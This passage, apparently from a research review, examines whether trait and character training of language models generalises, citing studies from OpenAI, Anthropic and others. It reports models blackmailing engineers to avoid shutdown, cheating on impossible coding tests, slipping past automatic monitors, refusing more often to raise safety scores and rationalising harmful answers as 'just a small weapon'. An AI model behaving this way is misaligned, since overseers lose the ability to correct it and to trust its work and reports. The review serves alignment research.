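| Qwen3.5-9B, SFT and GRPO | 0.983 | 0.865 | 0.708 | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SFT | 0.947 | 0.987 | 0.968 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SFT and GRPO | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.984 | 39% |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 0.946 | 0.991 | 0.982 | 25% |

After GRPO, the 9-billion-parameter model wrote better single messages than GPT-5.5 and scored highest of all 16 systems for natural wording, brevity and rhythm. Its conversations as a whole were much weaker, and GRPO made them very slightly worse. Size alone may not explain the gap between the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter models, because the larger models reasoned before each message and the trained smaller ones did not. Reasoning raised the untrained 9-billion-parameter model's score for whole conversations from 0.622 to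 0.789.

The reward's design may help explain why GRPO mainly improved single messages. Part of it shifts weight towards dimensions where the policy is weak, by multiplying each weight by 1.2 minus the policy's estimated ability. At the smaller model's level after SFT, the multiplier would be about 0.50 for keeping facts straight and about 0.23 for responding to emotion. But the weights for messages and for whole conversations are normalised separately, so a serious weakness in the whole conversation can shift weight from other whole-conversation dimensions but not from the 70% reserved for messages.

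The same judge produced these figures and supplied the training reward, and GRPO training used the same pairings of characters and scenarios as the test. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to that judge and those scenarios, and the study has no human ratings to check it against.

Song and colleagues found that repeatedly asking what happened next was often a sign of poor planning, and that a good conversation partner might instead show initiative by sharing a reaction, suggesting something to do or ending the chat gracefully.

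Their rules also discard any conversation in which the model mentions being an AI. That makes sense for imitating a character, but it is the opposite of Beam's rule that the model must always keep its identity as an AI assistant. The researchers write that a deployed system should tell users they are talking to an AI, so a developer who used this reward would have to disclose this some other way.

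## Whether training on traits carries over to new situations

A developer can't write a training conversation for every situation in which an assistant should admit doubt, disagree or hold back. Training on these traits is therefore much more useful if they carry over to situations that the training left out. Song and colleagues tested their chat models on scenarios used in training, so their results can't show whether the traits carry over. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI designed their June 2026 study of beneficial traits to test this.

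They started from earlier findings that models trained on one narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, began to deceive people or give harmful advice in unrelated conversations. This effect is called emergent misalignment. One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and later training selects among them. A model that learns to write insecure code may be learning to play a careless or malicious character, who would behave badly elsewhere too. If that is right, rewarding good behaviour in a few settings should select a character who behaves well in others.

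Results from existing models gave this idea some support. OpenAI's models had only weakly correlated scores on different alignment evaluations, but a single underlying factor accounted for 28% of the variation. When the scores were randomly shuffled, this figure was usually between 15% and 21%. The models therefore seem to differ in some general tendency, although most of the variation had other sources.

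### Fifteen traits in twelve settings

Each synthetic training conversation tests one of fifteen traits in one of twelve domains, such as health, law, education or engineering. A language model wrote the conversations, and the researchers steered it towards hard cases that neither ordinary helpfulness nor a blanket refusal would handle well. In one example, which tests downside-aware planning, a director wants the status lights on 620 robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes. Changing the lights requires new firmware, and most of the robots are in the middle of a task. Under the rubric, a response scores well if it chooses the least risky option, limits any update to a few robots that are charging, sets conditions for aborting it and admits the remaining risk.

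These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture for reinforcement learning. The baseline started from the same model and used the same computing power, but trained only on the standard mixture. Further runs changed what went into the 5%.

| Run | Conversations in the 5% | Reward for them | Main result against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | All twelve domains | Traits | Better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations |
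| Health and science excluded | The remaining domains | Traits | Better on health and mental-health evaluations |
| Health only | Health | Beneficial behaviour | Better on 17 of 19 non-health evaluations |
| Generic helpfulness | All twelve domains | Helpfulness and following instructions | No significant gain on 10 evaluations |

### Results on outside evaluations

The model trained on all domains scored an average of 0.607 on new conversations about seven of the traits, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. These conversations came from the same process as the training data, so the higher score shows that the model learned what the rubrics rewarded, but not whether it would behave the same way in other situations.

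The 53 outside evaluations are a better test. Other researchers and other OpenAI projects built them, with their own tasks and graders, to measure things like deception, reward hacking, sycophancy and the quality of health advice. The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 44 of them, and the mean gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Jagadeesh and colleagues counted 30 significant gains and 3 significant losses. The other 20 differences could be due to chance.

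In some sample responses, the trait-trained model makes different interaction decisions from the baseline. One user describes itchy eyes every spring and demands a definite diagnosis. The baseline calls it classic hay fever, while the trait-trained model says that hay fever is by far the most likely cause but that it can't be certain online. Another user is about to stop taking a benzodiazepine (a sedative) alone at home, doesn't want a doctor and asks only for calming films. The baseline lists five films, while the trait-trained model first warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and urges the user to arrange a safe taper, then suggests films for someone already on a supervised plan. A reward for doing what the user asked would probably be higher for the baseline's list of films.

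### Training on health conversations alone

The twelve domains span many subjects, so some of the outside evaluations may have resembled the training conversations. The health-only run reduces this overlap. Its 5% consisted of conversations like those OpenAI normally uses for health training, with rewards for beneficial behaviour, and the researchers then tested the model on other subjects. It did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, with a mean gain of 11.3 points. Fourteen gains and one loss were significant. The table gives four of the results, and higher scores mean better behaviour.

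| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking in impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment (difference not significant) | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The coding result is the most striking, because a conversation about symptoms has little in common with a programming task whose tests cannot be passed honestly. Jagadeesh and colleagues write that this transfer initially surprised them and partly inspired the study. But with a score of only 0.400, the model was still far from reliable.

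The run without health or science conversations tested transfer in the opposite direction. The resulting model also improved on health and mental-health evaluations, some of which use rubrics written by physicians. Training in fields such as law and engineering apparently helped it give better medical advice.

Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that these tests may resemble the training more than they appear to. A truthful answer about a drug trial and an honest report about failing code could both depend on the same tendency not to deceive. They see this as part of their hypothesis, because training in one area would affect another through such a shared tendency.

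### The same conversations with a different reward

Unlike the baseline, the trait-trained model was trained on unusually difficult conversations and rewarded for the traits. To separate the effects of these two differences, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for being helpful and following instructions.

The researchers compared the models on ten representative evaluations, five about health and mental health and five about topics such as deception, unnecessary clarification and compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec. The model trained with the trait rewards improved significantly on seven of them, while the model trained with the helpfulness reward improved significantly on none.

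This is the strongest evidence in the study that the reward matters. Exposure to hard conversations about risk and honesty was not enough, and neither was a reward for general helpfulness. If a helpfulness grader gives the list of films and the warning similar scores, the reward does not teach the policy to warn.

The control kept the conversations fixed, so it doesn't show how much the choice of conversations matters. The health-only run used conversations similar to OpenAI's usual health training data, which suggests that developers don't need to write conversations specifically to test traits. But health questions often involve risk or doubt, whereas a request to reword an email gives a model few chances to be untruthful or reckless. Rewarding traits on requests like that might teach the model much less.

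The two rewards may also have differed in how specific their criteria were. The trait rewards came from criteria written for each conversation. If the helpfulness grader used the same general criteria every time, part of the gap could be due to those criteria being vague, since Gunjal and colleagues found that models trained with a generic list of criteria did less well than models trained with rubrics for individual prompts. A stricter control would give each conversation its own detailed helpfulness rubric.

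The control also doesn't show whether a developer needs fifteen traits. One reward for behaving responsibly might have worked just as well. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite 2023 Anthropic research in which a single principle, to do what is best for humanity, partly generalised beyond a list of specific bad traits. To find out what the division into traits contributes, researchers would need to compare one broad reward with fifteen narrow ones.

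### Refusals, test-taking and chance

A model can do well on many safety tests just by refusing more often. On the alignment evaluations, the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time and the baseline 13.2%. In everyday conversations, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%.

To check whether refusals explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at prompts that neither model had refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. More refusals may account for part of the gain on some tests, however. On an evaluation of unhealthy emotional reliance on the assistant, for instance, the score rose from 0.825 to 1.000, and refusals also rose by 33 percentage points.

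The model may also have learned to recognise tests and behave better in them. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use data from real ChatGPT traffic or other production use, which should look less like a test. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but its mean gain across all 16 was only 3.6 points, which implies a mean of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Real requests may leave less room for improvement than tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. But the training conversations were synthetic, so some of what the model learned may apply mainly to other artificial prompts. The 3.6-point gain is probably the better guide to what an ordinary user would see.

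Chance differences between training runs may also have affected the results, and the reported error bars cover only variation between test samples. The trait-trained model scored 7.1 points higher on a test of software engineering, which is odd because its training conversations were about truthfulness and fairness. Care and honesty may help with programming, or this run may have scored higher by chance. Chance is less likely to explain the alignment results, since all three runs with rewards for beneficial behaviour improved and the one with a helpfulness reward did not.

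The evaluations also cover only some of the choices an assistant makes in conversation. Most concern honesty, harm or cheating, though some test for sycophancy and unnecessary clarification. A model that becomes more honest in new situations won't necessarily learn when to keep an answer short or when an interruption is welcome, and users differ more on those choices.

### Resistance to later pressure

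Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested persistence, their term for whether good behaviour survives attempts to undo it. In one test, they began each conversation with instructions telling the model to play a harmful character. On five health and mental-health evaluations, an instruction to give bad medical advice lowered the baseline's average score by 0.25 and the trait-trained model's by 0.12. An instruction to give careful medical advice raised both models' scores by about the same amount, so the trait-trained model had not become harder to instruct in general.

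In the second test, the researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and measured how much their behaviour worsened on other subjects. The trait-trained model's behaviour worsened much less than the comparison model's. But the comparison model had not been through any reinforcement learning, so the benefit might come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the trait rewards. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and warn that training that makes a good character harder to change could also entrench a bad one.

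### An open replication

OpenAI has not published its training data or environments, so other researchers can't repeat the study exactly. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, built their own version from open models and open training environments and released their code, data and trained models. They ran 100 steps of GRPO, each with 32 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt, or about 51,000 rollouts in all. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of all the model's parameters and so needs fewer computing resources.

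The replication succeeded on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model's trait scores rose in domains left out of training, it improved on alignment benchmarks, and it became more resistant to prompts to play a harmful character. The original result is therefore unlikely to have depended on an undisclosed detail of OpenAI's data.

Results were much weaker on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic conversations weren't good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models have less room to improve. Both explanations are plausible because GRPO teaches a model little when it already handles most of the conversations well. If they are right, developers would need harder conversations or stricter rubrics for each new generation of models. Alternatively, the effect may depend on the kind of model, and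 three models are too few to rule that out.

### Teaching a written character

Besides rewarding traits in conversations, developers can shape a model's character by describing it in a document and teaching the model both the document and the reasons behind it. Anthropic studied this approach after finding that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, with some blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down.

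*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the obvious remedy, training on similar dilemmas, improved older Claude models' scores on the original test but not their behaviour in separate audits. The research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* points out that such training also makes the test less useful, because a good score is then weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

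Training on more distant material worked better. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Jagadeesh and colleagues, who discuss this work, report that documents giving reasons for good behaviour improved results on held-out tests more than demonstrations alone, and that some of the benefit survived later reinforcement learning.

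Both companies found that good behaviour carried over to situations quite different from the training examples, but they used different methods. Jagadeesh and colleagues relied on rewards and used no documents to prepare their model for the traits, while Anthropic chose what its model read and imitated.

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) made a version of character training available to outside researchers. It used constitutions for eleven characters, including a humorous one, a caring one and a malevolent one, to train three open models. The training combined examples of each character's responses with text in which the model reflected on its own character. The resulting characters withstood adversarial prompts better than those created by a system prompt or by adjusting the model's internal activity, and the training had little effect on general ability. Training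 can therefore give a model a fairly stable character, but a malevolent character can be stable too, so stability is not evidence of good behaviour.

### When later training rewards the opposite

Models usually go through more training after character training. Later reinforcement learning may accidentally reward behaviour that the constitution forbids, for example when a coding environment gives full marks to a program that cheats. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) created this conflict on purpose.

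One study trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. The study included the last two because the original model lacked these preferences, which made it easy to see whether training had worked. Training began with synthetic documents about the rules, moved on to example answers that followed them, and ended with GRPO, using a judge that scored answers against the constitution. By the end, the model almost always chose American companies and the cheeses named in the constitution.

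The other rules carried over unevenly even before any conflict. The character-trained models cheated less than the original model on short written tasks whose prompts revealed a flaw in the grading, but about as often on software tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. In fictional dilemmas like those Anthropic had studied, two of the three versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original.

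The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of new disguised requests, up from 8%. The character-trained models had reached 60%, and after 120 steps their rate was close to the original model's. Rewarding the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the increase, but the rate still reached 65%. When the constitution had no rule against harm, the rate rose about as slowly, so the delay did not depend on that rule.

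Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models reasoned that their rules did not apply, for instance because a homemade blade is "just a small weapon". The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. Here the written character mostly changed how the models justified harmful answers. It may still help developers, who could search the models' reasoning for such arguments during training.

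A second experiment used coding environments that rewarded cheating. The character-trained models learned to cheat on new coding tasks too, and on one set of tasks, automatic monitors caught fewer of their cheats than of the original model's. Khursheed and colleagues then filled about a quarter of each training step with questions about the constitution, including questions about not gaming a measure, and rewarded good answers. Training the models to give good answers in conversation did not reduce cheating in the coding tasks.

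Much of the character survived outside the behaviour the new rewards targeted. After training in the coding environments, the models still cheated about half as often as the original model on the short written tasks. After learning to answer harmful requests, they lied barely more than before on a test of honesty under pressure, whereas the original model lied more. They mostly kept their preference for the listed cheeses, but their preference for America often weakened.

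These experiments are deliberately extreme. Half the prompts in the first contained the mathematical disguise, and every coding environment in the second allowed cheating. The researchers used one fairly small model and trained it only once on each constitution.

### Do reasons help?

Khursheed and colleagues also compared three versions of their constitution. One gave no reason for the rules, one said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from the rule about favouring America. The models behaved similarly with all three versions, both before and after the conflicting rewards.

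Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* compared training on explanations with training on demonstrations, while all three versions here used the same mixture of documents, examples and rewards, so the two results needn't conflict. The reasons used here were also unusual. In the third version, the model avoids harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. This is a weak reason to refuse one particular request, and concern for the people who might be hurt could work better. The result shows that adding a reason doesn't always help, but it is weak evidence about whether good reasons do.

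### Do the findings conflict?

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is more pessimistic than OpenAI's study or *Teaching Claude Why*. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also points to recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, despite extensive alignment training.

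Other results support him. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported on training models on documents about how AIs behave. Most of the effect disappeared after the models were trained to reason, and it did not extend to realistic tests with chats and agents.

| Work | What the training taught | Where researchers looked for it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Traits, through rewards | 53 outside evaluations | Mean gain of 9.1 points |
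| Samyani and Jozdien | Traits, through rewards | New domains and alignment benchmarks | Clear gains on one model, much weaker on two |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Ethical advice, a constitution and stories | Fictional dilemmas | Large improvement |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Dilemmas like those in the test | Separate audits | No improvement |
| Khursheed and colleagues | A constitution, then rewards for breaking it | New cases of the rewarded misbehaviour | Character gave little protection |
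| Khursheed and colleagues | The same | Other behaviour | Character partly survived |
| OpenAI | Documents about AI behaviour | Realistic chats and agent tasks | Little effect |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different standards of success. Jagadeesh and colleagues ask whether average scores rise on unfamiliar tests, while Lindsey asks whether a model behaves well in every context, so both can be right about the same model. For example, health training nearly tripled the score for avoiding reward hacking in impossible coding tasks. This is impressive transfer, but a model that scores 0.400 would still cheat often enough to worry anyone who relied on its code.

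The rest of the training also matters. Training on OpenAI's health conversations reduced cheating in code, while training on the constitution questions in the study by Khursheed and colleagues did not. Reflection's equation for the spread of behaviours suggests a reason. Conversations about health or honesty may slightly discourage cheating in general, but when every coding environment rewards cheating, this small effect is opposed by a large, direct incentive to cheat. OpenAI's standard mixture may have accidentally rewarded some cheating, but presumably much less. The two studies also used different models and methods, so this explanation is only a plausible guess. A developer could test it by keeping the trait conversations fixed and varying the share of coding tasks that reward cheating.

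In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, published in August 2026, AI agents searched for ways to train small open models out of failures such as deception. Anthropic's full report shows that the best method against deception also worked in a separate audit with multi-turn conversations and on a model 4.5 times as large. But the researchers did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Khursheed and colleagues, whose own experiments rewarded behaviour opposite to the trained character, suggest that character training may survive later reinforcement learning that doesn't reward such behaviour.

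None of these studies yet allows a developer to predict, before training, which traits will carry over. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) attempts to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. For now, a developer who rewards honesty in medical conversations has to test separately whether the assistant is also honest about its code, and test again after every later round of training.
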